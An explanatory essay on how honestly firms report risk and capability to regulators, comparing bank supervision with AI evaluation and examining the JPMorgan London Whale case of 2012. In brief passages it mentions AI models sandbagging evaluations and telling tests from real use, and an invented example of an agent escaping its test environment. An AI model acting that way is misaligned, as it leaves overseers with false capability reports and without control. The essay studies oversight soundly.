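# How honestly companies report risk and capability to regulators

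## What regulators must learn from the firms they oversee

In regulatory reporting, a firm tells a public authority what risks it is running. A bank reports how much it has lent and how much it could lose on its trading. A company that runs driverless cars reports crashes. A company that trains artificial intelligence reports what its models can do, under newer and less extensive rules. The authority uses these reports to decide whether to require more capital against losses, restrict an activity or leave the firm alone, and most of the figures in them come from the firm itself. Some have turned out to be false, and others were incomplete, late, or true only by a measure the firm had chosen. They can all look much the same to the official who receives them.

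Banking supplies the richest evidence because its supervisors have decades of practice. A supervisor is a public body that continuously examines a firm and can demand information from it. One example is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees nationally chartered banks in the United States. In AI, the nearest counterpart is usually a government evaluator, a public body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These evaluators test models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems.

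### Why the figures come from the firm

No outsider could compile a large bank's figures alone, because the bank holds the record of every loan and trade, runs the models that estimate risk from those records, and knows what it plans to buy or sell next month. Under the U.S. Code, national banks therefore write their own "reports of condition" for the OCC, and an officer of the bank declares each one true "to the best of his knowledge and belief". The Federal Reserve's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also require a bank to check its own trading-risk model by comparing its last 250 days of trading losses with the limits the model had produced for those days.

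Bank supervisors do check what banks report. The Basel Committee, a body of bank regulators from many countries, sets the international standard for their work in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria*, which consists of 29 principles. Under one of them, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, the supervisor "independently verifies" banks' reports through on-site examinations or outside experts. On-site examiners can open a loan file or ask for the trade records behind a total, but they work from samples and cannot inspect unwritten plans.

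AI developers have a larger advantage over their regulators. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers hold critical information that policymakers and other outsiders lack, including what data they trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on the company's own tests. Developers keep some of this private for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure. An outsider cannot simply rebuild the model to check, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

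The information gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but a model that only staff can use gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that regulators cannot reliably find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Regulators need information to know where to look, but can get it only by looking. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors sit on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must file detailed trial protocols before they test anything. The gap matters more because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the leading companies have internal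 systems more capable than anything the public can use.

Until recently, governments learned of a new model only when the company announced it or volunteered the information earlier, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Lawmakers have since begun using the computing power used to train a model as a rough proxy for how dangerous it might be. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more and outsiders check their safety claims.

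### The numbers in a bank's report

A regulatory metric is a number that a rule or a supervisor uses to judge risk. Two of them come up often in banking.

The first concerns capital, which is a bank's assets minus its debts. It is the owners' stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. A capital requirement is the minimum a bank must keep. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets total capital at no less than 8% of risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists American weights including 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most first mortgages, and 100% for most lending to companies. At these weights, a bank with $100 million of corporate loans and $100 million of first mortgages has RWA of $150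 million and needs $12 million of capital. If the whole $200 million were in mortgages, it would need only $8 million.

Weights from a published table leave little room for dispute over a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). With a supervisor's approval, however, banks may calculate some of their RWA with their own models, and the result then depends a good deal on who does the calculation. In an illustration from the Basel Committee, an imaginary bank has RWA of 76 by its own methods and 140 by the standard formulas. At 8%, the required capital on identical assets would be 6.1 or 11.2, even though the bank has not lied about anything. The rules limit this reduction by requiring the bank to use at least 72.5% of the standard RWA figure, which is 101.5 in this case.

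Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days in a 250-day year. Backtesting means counting the days when losses exceeded the reported VaR. Too many such days can raise the bank's capital requirement.

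VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begins but doesn't measure how bad those days get, so a portfolio that loses $101 million on them can have the same VaR as one that loses $1 billion. This is one reason to prefer expected shortfall, which the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines as the average of the losses beyond VaR. Basel has moved its own capital rules for trading to expected shortfall. VaR also depends on which period of history the modeller uses, so data from a calm year produces a low figure.

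### What an AI developer measures

AI has no such settled metrics. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyber attack or biology. An evaluator might give the model 40 hacking exercises and count how many it solves.

The count depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that solves 4 of the 40 in a plain chat window might solve 12 when it can run code and try each exercise five times (the figures are invented). Bengio and colleagues report similar sensitivity in red-teaming, where testers act as attackers. The team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results significantly. Elicitation affects a capability score roughly as the choice of model affects VaR, but there is no standard formula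 to compare with a low score from weak elicitation.

Developers tie these tests to decisions through a safety framework, a published plan stating which safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches certain capability levels. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A score just under a threshold can let a company avoid expensive safeguards, much as reporting lower risk-weighted assets reduces the capital a bank must hold.

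### Four kinds of report

What firms tell their overseers falls into four kinds. The examples below are invented, and the same bank and the same developer appear throughout.

| Kind of report | The bank | The AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Present exposure or capability | The trading desk's one-day VaR on 31 March was $100 million. | The new model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises. |
| Planned reduction | The desk will cut its positions by a third before December. | The model will stay unreleased until a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens. |
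| Method behind a metric | From April, the VaR model will use four years of prices instead of one. | The model could run code and had five attempts at each exercise; one success counted as a solution. |
| Incident | On 9 May the desk lost $310 million in a day. | On 9 May an agent under test got out of its closed environment and reached an outside server. |

An examiner with the trade data can recompute a bank's exposure on 31 March. A promise to cut positions is harder to check. The supervisor has to wait to see whether the bank keeps it, and the risk may be growing in the meantime. If the bank breaks the promise, it may be because markets moved or managers changed their minds, and the promise was dishonest only if the bank never meant to keep it.

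The other numbers are hard to use without a description of the method. Solving twelve exercises in five attempts each is a different result from solving all twelve on the first try, and a supervisor who does not know about the switch to four years of prices will misread April's VaR. Incidents are the clearest problem, because a firm often has good reason to keep them quiet and no one else may notice if nothing outside the company broke.

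### How a report can mislead

The simplest way for a firm to mislead a regulator is to make a false statement. For example, a bank might report a value at risk (VaR) of $100 million when its own system shows $160 million. This is also dangerous for the bank, because an investigator may find the true number in that system.

A company can mislead a regulator by omission even if everything it reports is true. A developer might report that its model solved 12 of 40 exercises but leave out that a newer version, which its engineers already use, solved 25. Whether this breaks a rule depends on what the evaluator asked for, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the newer version is unlikely to ask about it.

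Aggregation hides a part inside a total or an average. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of chemistry tasks, 10% of biology tasks and 75% of cyber tasks. The 30% average is accurate but nearly useless to anyone worried about hacking. A bank can hide risk the same way by reporting one VaR for all its desks while a single desk doubles its risk and the others reduce theirs.

A bank's reported risk can also fall because the bank has changed how it measures risk. Suppose it adopts a new VaR model and the figure drops from $100 million to $60 million, even though its trades haven't changed. The new model may well be better, but a supervisor who sees only the totals will mistake the drop for a cut in risk. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, measured risk fell while the positions grew. The obvious protection is for the bank to run both models for a while and report both results.

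The choice of reporting date can also make a company look better than it is. In window dressing, a bank shrinks a reported figure for the reporting date and lets it grow again afterwards, for example by selling assets on 30 March and buying them back on 2 April. In AI, a report can mislead in the same way without any deliberate manipulation. Kwon and Casper point out that companies keep training their internal systems and connecting them to other systems, whereas compliance checks cover a single moment. A developer that tests a model in March may be running a rather different system in May.

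When a firm reports late, the supervisor acts on outdated information. If the bank reports its 9 May loss in July, the report can be entirely accurate and still come too late for the supervisor to intervene. Some delay is innocent, since firms need time to work out what happened and occasionally discover an incident weeks later. The date the firm learned of the incident therefore matters at least as much for judging its conduct as the date it reported it.

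Honest error is last on the list and probably the one people underrate most. A clerk may enter a loan under the wrong risk weight or, more seriously, a whole industry may make the same mistake.

### Misinformed without a lie

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee concluded that losses in most banks' trading books had been significantly higher than the minimum capital its rules required. A bank could have followed those rules fully and still have given its supervisor a badly wrong idea of the danger. The Committee responded by making banks calculate a second, "stressed" value at risk (VaR) from a year of heavy losses, in addition to the one from the most recent year.

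Self-interest also played a part. The Congressional Research Service explains that banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because they yielded more than other assets with the same risk weight. That weight was too low, and the securities lost far more than expected, so banks had an incentive to buy assets whose risk the rule understated. The reported numbers would be the same whether banks were gaming the rule or simply investing as usual under a bad one.

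AI reporting has a source of error that bank reporting does not, because a model can behave differently when it is being tested. Experimenters have observed models doing worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A developer may therefore report a misleadingly low score in good faith. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that even when disclosure removes secrecy, it cannot close the gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can understand, and that AI inspectors have no equivalent of counting a country's centrifuges. That may be too pessimistic about future testing methods, but it explains why complete candour from a developer would not be enough.

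Even when someone did mean to mislead the regulator, it is hard to prove because many people share the work. A trader values the positions, a modeller picks the years of data, someone in finance adds up the desks' figures, and an officer signs the report to the best of his knowledge. Each may have believed his own part was right. A change that makes the firm look better usually has a technical case behind it, sometimes a good one, and an investigator has to show that the case was a pretext.

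Regulators can seldom tell from backtesting results alone whether a bank's risk model is accurate or whether the bank is honest. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gives the probabilities. A perfectly accurate 99% value-at-risk (VaR) model will have exactly five losses larger than it predicted in 6.7% of 250-day samples, and a model that covers only 97% of days will have exactly five in 10.9%. Five such losses are therefore weak evidence that the model is bad, and even weaker evidence that the bank is dishonest.

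American banking law avoids part of the problem by not always requiring proof of intent. The U.S. Code's *Penalty for failure to make reports* has three tiers. A national bank with reasonable procedures that makes an unintentional error, or accidentally files slightly late, faces up to $2,000 a day. The bank must prove that the error was inadvertent. If it cannot, it faces up to $20,000 a day for a false or misleading report, and the OCC does not have to prove anyone's state of mind. Only the top tier requires that the bank acted knowingly or with reckless disregard. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, makes the same distinction in its own rules, set out in the eCFR, and publishes new maximum penalties every year.

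## JPMorgan in 2012: a portfolio said to be shrinking that tripled

In late January 2012, JPMorgan Chase told the OCC that one of its trading portfolios was "decreasing in size". The portfolio tripled in the first quarter and had lost at least $6.2 billion by December. Newspapers called the affair the London Whale, after rival traders' nickname for the JPMorgan employee in London whose trades were moving the market. Few cases of a bank misinforming its supervisor are so well documented. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the bank's emails, phone recordings and internal risk reports, and published its findings in March 2013 in a report of more than 300 pages, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

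### The portfolio

JPMorgan collects more in deposits than it lends, and a unit called the Chief Investment Office invested the difference, around $350 billion at the time. The office's London team also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives. The buyer of a credit derivative pays the seller a regular fee to take on the risk that a borrower will default, and the seller pays out if that happens. The buyer therefore gains when the borrower gets into financial trouble, and the seller gains when it doesn't.

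The bank described the portfolio as a hedge. A bank that lends to thousands of companies loses money in a recession, and contracts that pay out when companies default would offset some of the loss. Late in 2011 the portfolio made about $400 million when the parent company of American Airlines went bankrupt.

Traders often measure such a portfolio by its notional size, the amount of debt its contracts cover. The net figure leaves out purchases and sales that cancel each other. The subcommittee found that the portfolio's net figure grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. At that size, a 1% price move in the wrong direction costs $1.57 billion, though losing the full $157 billion would have required something like universal default.

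JPMorgan was never in danger. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2014) noted that the bank had $2.4 trillion in assets and earned $21.3 billion in 2012, 12% more than the year before, despite the losses. A smaller bank might not have survived a mistake of this size, and its supervisor would have had just as little warning.

### What the OCC heard in January

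The statement about the shrinking portfolio came at a meeting between OCC examiners and managers of the Chief Investment Office. It had some basis. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, a Yale case study by Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer had told the office in December to shrink the portfolio during 2012 to reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) before stricter international capital rules arrived.

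By the time of the meeting, however, the bank had information that suggested otherwise. On 26 January the traders had proposed buying more credit derivatives, and the portfolio had already lost about $100 million that month. The office also had an estimate that cutting RWA by $10 billion would cost $516 million, so making the cut the executives had asked for would mean a large, immediate loss. At that rate, cutting $20 billion would have cost more than $1 billion.

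According to Zeissler and colleagues, the December instructions required the traders to shrink the portfolio, keep the cost of doing so low, and still be able to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. Selling positions would satisfy only the first demand, so the traders bought contracts meant to offset the ones they already held, hoping to reduce risk-weighted assets without selling at a loss.

An OCC examiner who knew about the proposal and the $516 million estimate would have known to ask how the office would reduce the portfolio when doing so was so expensive, and why the traders wanted to buy. The examiners at the meeting heard only that the portfolio was getting smaller, which gave them a reason to worry less.

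### The reports that stopped

Besides meeting with the OCC, JPMorgan regularly sent it documents that should have shown within weeks that the January statement was wrong. The subcommittee found that several of these stopped arriving, or arrived without the important part, during the months when the portfolio was growing fastest.

| Report to the OCC | What happened in early 2012 | What it might have revealed |
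|---|---|---|
| The office's management reports | The OCC did not receive them for January to April | Changes in the office's positions and results |
| Valuation reports | The OCC did not receive them for February and March | Doubts about the prices the traders used |
| Profit figures | They arrived, but without a line for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio | The portfolio's mounting losses |

The profit figures combined the office's results, with no separate line for credit derivatives. In an office that managed $350 billion, gains on bonds could offset a bad month in credit derivatives and leave the total looking unremarkable.

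The evidence doesn't establish why the documents went missing. Reports can stop for ordinary reasons, such as a change of format or a manager leaving. But all the gaps left the supervisor knowing less about the troubled portfolio, and the subcommittee regarded them as part of how JPMorgan dodged oversight. The bank had also shown some reluctance to share this sort of data. According to a subcommittee finding highlighted by American Banker, a trade newspaper, chief executive Jamie Dimon "raised his voice in anger" at another executive after the bank resumed sending regulators the daily profits and losses of its investment bank, a separate division from the Chief Investment Office. That is evidence of an attitude towards regulators, but it doesn't connect Dimon to the Chief Investment Office's missing reports.

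### The understated losses

Even a full set of reports would have misled the OCC somewhat, because the portfolio's losses were larger than the traders were recording. Many credit derivatives have no single market price. Dealers quote a price to buy and a higher price to sell, so the holder has to choose a value, called a mark, to record each day. Holders usually choose the midpoint, so if dealers bid 98 and ask 102, the mark is 100.

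The subcommittee found that from late January the traders moved away from the midpoint and chose prices within the range that made their losses look smaller. A difference of a tenth of one per cent may look trivial on a single contract, but across $157 billion of net notional it is worth $157 million. One of the traders, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet that compared the recorded values with the midpoints, and by 16 March it showed a gap of $432 million. The spreadsheet is probably the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that the marks were honest judgements, because it shows that a trader was tracking the difference.

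Accounting rules do allow some judgement within the range of dealers' quotes, and JPMorgan's controllers reviewed the marks that spring and found them consistent with industry practice. The bank changed its position in July because, after listening to recordings of the traders' calls, it no longer trusted that they had chosen their prices in good faith. It corrected its first-quarter results by adding $660 million of losses, which raised the portfolio's loss for the quarter from the $719 million the office had recorded to nearly $1.4 billion.

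The false marks deceived people inside JPMorgan first, so an executive who gave the OCC the desk's figures in March might have believed them. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that evidence of the hidden losses had reached supervisors within the bank but mostly had not reached the top, according to American Banker. He rightly saw this as an argument against the bank's management, or against its size. It also makes it harder to say that "the bank" lied, since the people who knew about the marks were not always the people who spoke to the OCC.

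### Reassurance in April and May

The OCC learned from news reports on 6 April 2012 how enormous the positions of JPMorgan's London trader were. Its surprised examiners immediately asked the bank for more information. The bank sent them limited data and broad reassurance, and by the end of April the OCC considered the matter closed.

Meanwhile, the portfolio was deteriorating badly. On 10 April, the first trading day after the Easter weekend, the office put its loss for the day at $6 million, then revised it to $400 million ninety minutes later. On 13 April, in a call with stock analysts, Dimon dismissed the press coverage as "a complete tempest in a teapot".

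These assurances are harder to excuse than the January statement, which described plans for a year that had barely begun. In April the managers were answering specific questions about existing trades, and the bank could look up the portfolio's size and recorded losses. The flattering marks may still have misled the people answering, but even those marks showed hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. The subcommittee found that when examiners later asked about the valuations, the bank initially denied that there was a problem.

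On 10 May, JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank also stated in its quarterly report that day that its disclosure controls were effective. Disclosure controls are procedures meant to bring important information to the people who write a company's public reports. Two months later, the bank had to correct its first-quarter results.

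By then the OCC's examiners had lost patience with the explanation that the portfolio was a hedge. One of them called it a "make believe voodoo magic 'composite hedge'" in an internal email that May. Levin also criticized the explanation, saying that a bank that calls a trade a hedge should be able to identify the assets it protects and prove that it protects them. An examiner could have asked JPMorgan to do this at any time before 2012.

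### Could "decreasing" have been true?

The Chief Investment Office's finance chief told the subcommittee that in January he had been referring to risk-weighted assets (RWA), not the portfolio's size. This is technically possible, though it sounds like an excuse invented later. A bank's RWA model may treat a new contract as cancelling the risk of an old one, in which case a desk can buy more contracts and report lower RWA, as the traders hoped to do.

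The explanation still has several problems. The OCC understood him to be talking about size, and an examiner told that a portfolio is "decreasing in size" would not expect the trader to be buying more. If he did mean RWA, he left out the most important fact, that the office planned to reduce it by buying more. The plan also failed, because the portfolio's RWA rose along with its size.

The public evidence, including that last point, doesn't settle whether he was lying in January. That depends on what he knew about the traders' proposal and how likely he thought it was to go ahead. The December instruction counts in his favour, and he may simply have repeated the official plan after the traders had stopped following it.

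The case against JPMorgan is much stronger for February and March. Even if the bank was honest at the meeting, its statement soon stopped being true, and the bank did not correct it, although its own systems recorded the portfolio's size. A supervisor who hears about a planned reduction naturally assumes that the bank will mention it if the plan reverses. The missing reports made this worse, because they were the OCC's routine way to find out.

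The OCC itself concluded that JPMorgan had made no deliberate effort to mislead it. This conclusion deserves some weight because the agency was facing heavy criticism for missing the trades, and finding that the bank had lied would have given it an excuse. In March 2013, OCC spokesman Bryan Hubbard told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that the agency was "very disappointed that the bank misinformed the OCC". His statement is compatible with the OCC's conclusion, since a bank can misinform its supervisor without meaning to.

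JPMorgan's own account supports this less sinister reading. A task force of its managers, with help from outside lawyers, interviewed staff and reviewed emails and trading records. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) judged the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter to be poor. It added that scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept up with its growing complexity. On this account, the London traders made bad decisions, the office didn't tell headquarters how bad they were, and headquarters didn't look hard enough.

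The task force was far from independent, however. The journalist Stephen Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the exercise an inside job and pointed out that the final report described its view of Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". He had a point about how managers judge their boss, although the task force did say that Dimon could have better tested what others told him. When the report came out in January 2013, the bank said that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures (ABF Journal, 2013). It also praised him for responding forcefully once he understood how serious they were.

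The task force's account is most convincing on the bad trades and the confusion inside the bank, and less so on the bank's dealings with the OCC. Poor escalation explains why a senior executive might not have known the truth in February, but not why the bank stopped sending its supervisor the ordinary monthly reports, or why it answered questions in April with so little data after the financial press had taken an interest.

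On the available evidence, JPMorgan gave the OCC a misleading picture over several months, mostly by leaving things out. The marks look most like deliberate deception, and the traders' own managers were among those deceived. The evidence doesn't prove that the bank's leaders planned to fool the OCC.

### What the OCC already had

The OCC had enough information to be suspicious even without the missing reports. When a desk breaches a bank's internal risk limits, someone is supposed to ask why and whether the desk should cut its positions. From January to April 2012, the Chief Investment Office breached its limits more than 330 times, or about four times every working day. The bank reported these breaches to the OCC, which, according to the subcommittee, did not ask about them.

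JPMorgan withheld the portfolio's results and its changing size, but it kept reporting breaches of its risk limits, which were evidence that something was wrong. Perhaps the number of breaches was part of the problem, since limits breached four times a day could start to seem faulty. The bank dealt with the breaches partly by adopting a new value-at-risk (VaR) model that produced lower numbers, and the OCC did not question that either.

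The regulator also failed to notice that the monthly reports had stopped coming. This may be its most embarrassing failure, because someone with no knowledge of derivatives could have spotted the gap by keeping a list of the documents due each month and asking for any that hadn't arrived.

The subcommittee criticised the OCC for asking too little about two earlier warning signs. In 2011 the bank reported that the portfolio had breached the office's stress limits, which cap the losses a desk could suffer in a crisis, and it later reported the surprise gain of $400 million. A large, unexpected profit from a hedge should worry a supervisor almost as much as a loss, because a portfolio that can make $400 million on one bankruptcy can presumably lose a similar amount when its bets go wrong.

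The subcommittee also found that the OCC had "tolerated resistance" from JPMorgan when examiners asked for information. A bank has little reason to answer promptly and fully once it has learned that its supervisor will accept slow or partial answers. The OCC admitted shortcomings in its supervision. By early 2013 it had sent JPMorgan several letters demanding changes, issued a cease-and-desist order and lowered its rating of the bank's management.

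The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw the JPMorgan group as a whole, also missed opportunities to examine the Chief Investment Office, where it had identified risks years earlier. It planned to review the office's trading in 2008 and its risk management in 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that none of these took place. Staff were short of time, planning was weak, and the New York team lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation. The New York Fed also never discussed its concerns with the OCC, which it should have done under the Federal Reserve's own guidance.

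Such conversations were more necessary because JPMorgan traded the derivatives through the London branch of its national bank, which the OCC supervised, but ultimately recorded them in a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve was mainly responsible for examining. The Inspector General said that nobody could know whether the cancelled examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the losses. That is fair, because the portfolio was far smaller in 2010 than in 2012 and examiners could have approved of what they saw. But they would at least have known what the portfolio was when the bank told them it was shrinking.

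### The penalties

On 19 September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million, about sixteen days of its 2012 profits, to settle with the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The OCC's share was $300 million. In October the bank settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, for another $100 million.

The OCC called the trading "recklessly unsafe and unsound", in a passage quoted by Wall Street on Parade's *JPMorgan Chase Owns $2.2 Trillion in Stock Derivatives*, and faulted the bank for failing to ensure that examiners received significant information in time. In its settlement with the SEC, the bank admitted breaking securities law, which companies usually don't do. That admission covered its internal controls and disclosures and did not include lying to the OCC.

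British regulators came closest to penalising an individual for a lack of candour. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Achilles Macris £792,900 for failing to be open and cooperative with the British supervisor about the portfolio. Macris had run the office's international business from London.

American prosecutors concentrated on the marks, and in 2013 they charged Grout and his manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, with conspiring to hide the losses. Both men denied wrongdoing. Bruno Iksil, the trader nicknamed the Whale, avoided charges by agreeing to cooperate, and the case depended heavily on his testimony. Neither defendant came to the United States to face trial, and in 2015 a Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo. In July 2017 the Justice Department reviewed Iksil's recent statements and writings, no longer believed it could rely on him as a witness, and dropped the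 charges. The SEC dropped its civil case against the two men the following month, so the allegations never went to trial.

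## JPMorgan's risk model: how measured risk fell while positions grew

In late January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's value-at-risk (VaR) fell by half overnight because the office changed the model used to calculate it, while keeping the same positions. Its traders then bought billions of dollars more in credit derivatives, and their VaR never exceeded its limit under the new model.

The subcommittee used the bank's emails to trace this change and two other attempts to lower the portfolio's measured risk. Levin later summarised the evidence in a letter to three bank regulators, on the letterhead of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012). The year must be a mistake, because Levin cites a hearing in March 2013.

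### A new model and an old limit

JPMorgan calculated VaR at 99% confidence for regulatory capital and at 95% for its internal limits and public filings. At 95%, losses should have exceeded the figure on about one day in twenty. The subcommittee found no public policy reason for giving regulators and investors different numbers. The January change affected the 95% figure.

In the early summer of 2011, Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the office's credit trading, had asked its senior quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new VaR models that would produce lower results. In October he asked for another model, this one to calculate the VaR reported in public filings. Hagan told the subcommittee that he was under pressure to work quickly, and he finished in two months. Meanwhile, the portfolio was growing and its VaR was getting close to the limit.

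In January the office exceeded its own VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed JPMorgan over its bank-wide limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit while the office hurried its new model through approval. On 20 January a senior risk executive received an email with an estimate that the new model would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%, enough to bring the office well under its limits. The bank's Model Review Group, which checked models before use, approved the model despite still having questions about how it worked and how the office would run it. On the model's first day in use, the portfolio's VaR dropped by 50%.

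The bank did not lower the limit to match. Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of $100 million and the old model puts its VaR at $110 million, so it is 10% over. A new model halves every measurement, which brings the same positions down to $55 million. The desk can now add positions with a VaR of $45 million, which the old model would have measured at $90 million. At the limit, its VaR under the old model would be $200 million. If the bank had halved the limit too, the desk would still have been 10% over and would still have had to explain the excess.

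Dimon testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June, acknowledging that the new model "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take", according to Treasury & Risk's *Dimon grilled on risk model* (2012).

In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. Investors who read the April figure had no way of knowing about the higher one. Dimon has denied misleading shareholders, the Los Angeles Times reported, and he told the senators that on 13 April the bank was "still unaware that the model might have contributed to the problem". That may well be true, but it concerns only the model's part in the losses. Risk managers had known since January that the model would cut the VaR figure.

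The subcommittee compared the two models and concluded that the old one had been much more accurate. But even the old model was not a good guide to how large losses could be. According to Levin's letter, the portfolio lost as much as $570 million in a single day, more than four times the old model's average estimate for the quarter and more than eight times the new one's.

### The spreadsheets

The bank later admitted that it had implemented the new model poorly. Staff typed trading data into spreadsheets by hand instead of drawing on an automated database, and they made mistakes. The formulas that linked the spreadsheets needed repeated corrections, which caused further problems.

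JPMorgan's own task force found one particularly damaging spreadsheet error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate went from 100 to 102, it calculated 2 divided by 202, or about 1%, instead of 2 divided by 101, or about 2%. Every movement looked half as large as it was, and the task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

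Nobody has shown that anyone made this mistake on purpose, and it looks like an ordinary slip by people in a hurry. But it produced the result everyone was expecting. If a formula error had doubled the office's VaR during a limit breach, the traders would presumably have found it quickly.

### Buying more to reduce risk-weighted assets

The office was also under orders to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The bank wanted to buy back more of its own shares, and lower RWA would leave more capital free for that. In December 2011 the head of the office, Ina Drew, told colleagues that the bank was trying to put together a submission to regulators that would allow the larger buybacks.

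Martin-Artajo responded that month with a proposal to cut RWA by about $7 billion by changing three of the models used in the calculation, and by $2 billion by changing the positions. In January, a presentation from the trader Bruno Iksil put the portfolio's RWA at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under a model the office was developing. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, switching models would have freed about $1.6 billion of capital without any trades. Hagan had supplied the lower estimate, but he told the subcommittee that it was "not realistic" because the bank's central modelling group might well refuse to adopt his changes.

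Selling would have cost up to $516 million, so Drew asked whether the traders could reduce risk-weighted assets without a "fire sale". They bought offsetting positions instead.

An invented example shows why this was tempting. A desk has bought credit derivatives covering $10 billion of risky companies' debt, so it gains if those companies get into trouble. It then sells derivatives covering $9 billion of safer companies' debt to offset that position. Its net exposure falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, but its gross exposure, which counts both sides in full, rises to $19 billion. The table compares this with selling derivatives the desk already holds, assuming prices move by 1% of the debt covered.

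| What the desk does | Net exposure | Gross exposure | Loss if both sides get 1% cheaper | Loss if the bought side gets 1% cheaper and the sold side 1% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sells derivatives covering $9 billion on safer companies | $1 billion | $19 billion | $10 million | $190 million |
| Sells nine-tenths of what it has | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

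As long as the two sides move together, offsetting works as well as selling and avoids the cost of getting out. If they stop moving together, the desk loses on both sides, and loses nearly twice as much as if it had done nothing. A model fitted to a period when risky and safe companies rose and fell together will treat the second and third rows as almost the same.

Offsetting is normal and often sensible for a bank. Rules that ignored it altogether would make banks hold capital against risks they had really got rid of. But offsetting reduces risk only to the extent that the two sides match, and JPMorgan's didn't match closely. By March the portfolio held more than a hundred different credit derivatives on companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The companies varied in financial strength, and the contracts ran for one to ten years. Because of each of these differences, gains on one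 side might not cover losses on the other.

The real portfolio also did worse than the invented one, because its net size tripled too. Contracts on safe companies usually move less in price than contracts on risky ones, so a trader needs more of them to offset the same risk, and each new purchase can create an imbalance that seems to require another. Risk.net's *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* quotes Iksil as saying, "The book continues to grow more and more monstrous."

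On 23 March, Drew ordered the traders to stop. A week later Achilles Macris, who ran the London office, circulated a "crisis action plan" that was still about meeting the RWA target for the end of June.

### The $6.3 billion warning

One of the bank's models did detect the danger. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets, at 99% confidence. JPMorgan had started sending the results to its divisions in 2011 because the results were used to calculate risk-weighted assets (RWA), but it did not use them to manage risk day to day.

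The measure for the Chief Investment Office more than quadrupled in less than seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion at the end of February 2012. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, called the result "garbage" and said it was "difficult for us to imagine". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the head of the bank's Quantitative Research group, defended it, pointing out that the office had added $33 billion of credit derivatives over the same period.

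His explanation should have been convincing, because anyone could look up the trades it described. Even if Weiland distrusted the model, he could have asked why the portfolio had grown by $33 billion despite orders to shrink it. Levin argued that the warning came early enough to prevent the very large trades of late March, which made the losses much worse.

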